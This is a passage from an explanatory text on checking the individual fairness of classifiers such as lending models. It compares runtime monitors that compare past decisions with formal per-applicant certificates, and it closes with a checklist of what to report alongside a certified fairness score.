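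The monitor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model's size doesn't matter. Gupta and colleagues monitored image classifiers with over 350 million parameters in at most a few seconds per decision, and ran the monitors on a history of 10.5 million entries. Models trained for robustness or fairness had fewer violations, but most still had some.

A monitor can also catch problems that a proof about the model doesn't cover. If a lender installs a new version of its model in June, each version may be fair to an applicant even though the two give that applicant different predictions. A monitor that stores past decisions can detect that similar people got different answers in May and July. If it also records final outcomes, it can detect when a clerk overrides the model for some applicants but not others.

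However, a monitor can only compare people who have applied. A lender that refuses every woman will not trigger an alarm until a man with a sufficiently similar record applies and gets a loan. With many numerical features, there may be no such man among the applicants, and the monitor could go decades without raising an alarm. A certificate covers the similar man whether or not he exists, and the lender can obtain it before making the decision, whereas a monitor detects a violation only after at least one of the two people has received a questionable decision.

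The number of alarms also depends on the length of the history. Suppose two random applicants have a one-in-a-million chance of being similar and getting different labels. A history of 1,000 decisions then contains 0.5 violations on average, and one of 100,000 contains about 5,000. Raw violation counts are therefore a poor way to compare lenders of different sizes.

As long as the classifier stays the same, a certificate for one applicant guarantees that all similar applicants get the same label. Two similar applicants can therefore violate fairness only if neither has a certificate. If 90.5% of applicants have one, the monitor has to check fewer than 1% of all pairs. A lender who also wants to detect clerks' overrides or changes between versions of the classifier still has to compare all applicants.

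### What to report with a certificate

A reader needs the following information to interpret a certified score:

- The similarity relation as a formula, with each tolerance in the feature's own unit.
- The exact version of the classifier, including its data preparation and, for a forest, its voting rule.
- The tool and abstract domain, and whether the analysis is complete for this classifier and relation.
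- The time limit per person and the hardware.
- Separate counts of people with a certificate, people with a counterexample and undecided cases. With 181, 12 and 7, for example, the classifier is fair to between 90.5% and 94% of the test set.
- How the analyst selected the test set, whether anyone used it to choose the model, and the interval for the wider population. Scores for separate groups need their own intervals.
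- For a global result, the range of every feature, whether the share refers to volume or regions, and any confidence threshold, along with evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.
- The score and balanced accuracy of the classifier next to those of a constant classifier and, if a sensitive attribute can vary, of the same type of model trained without that attribute.
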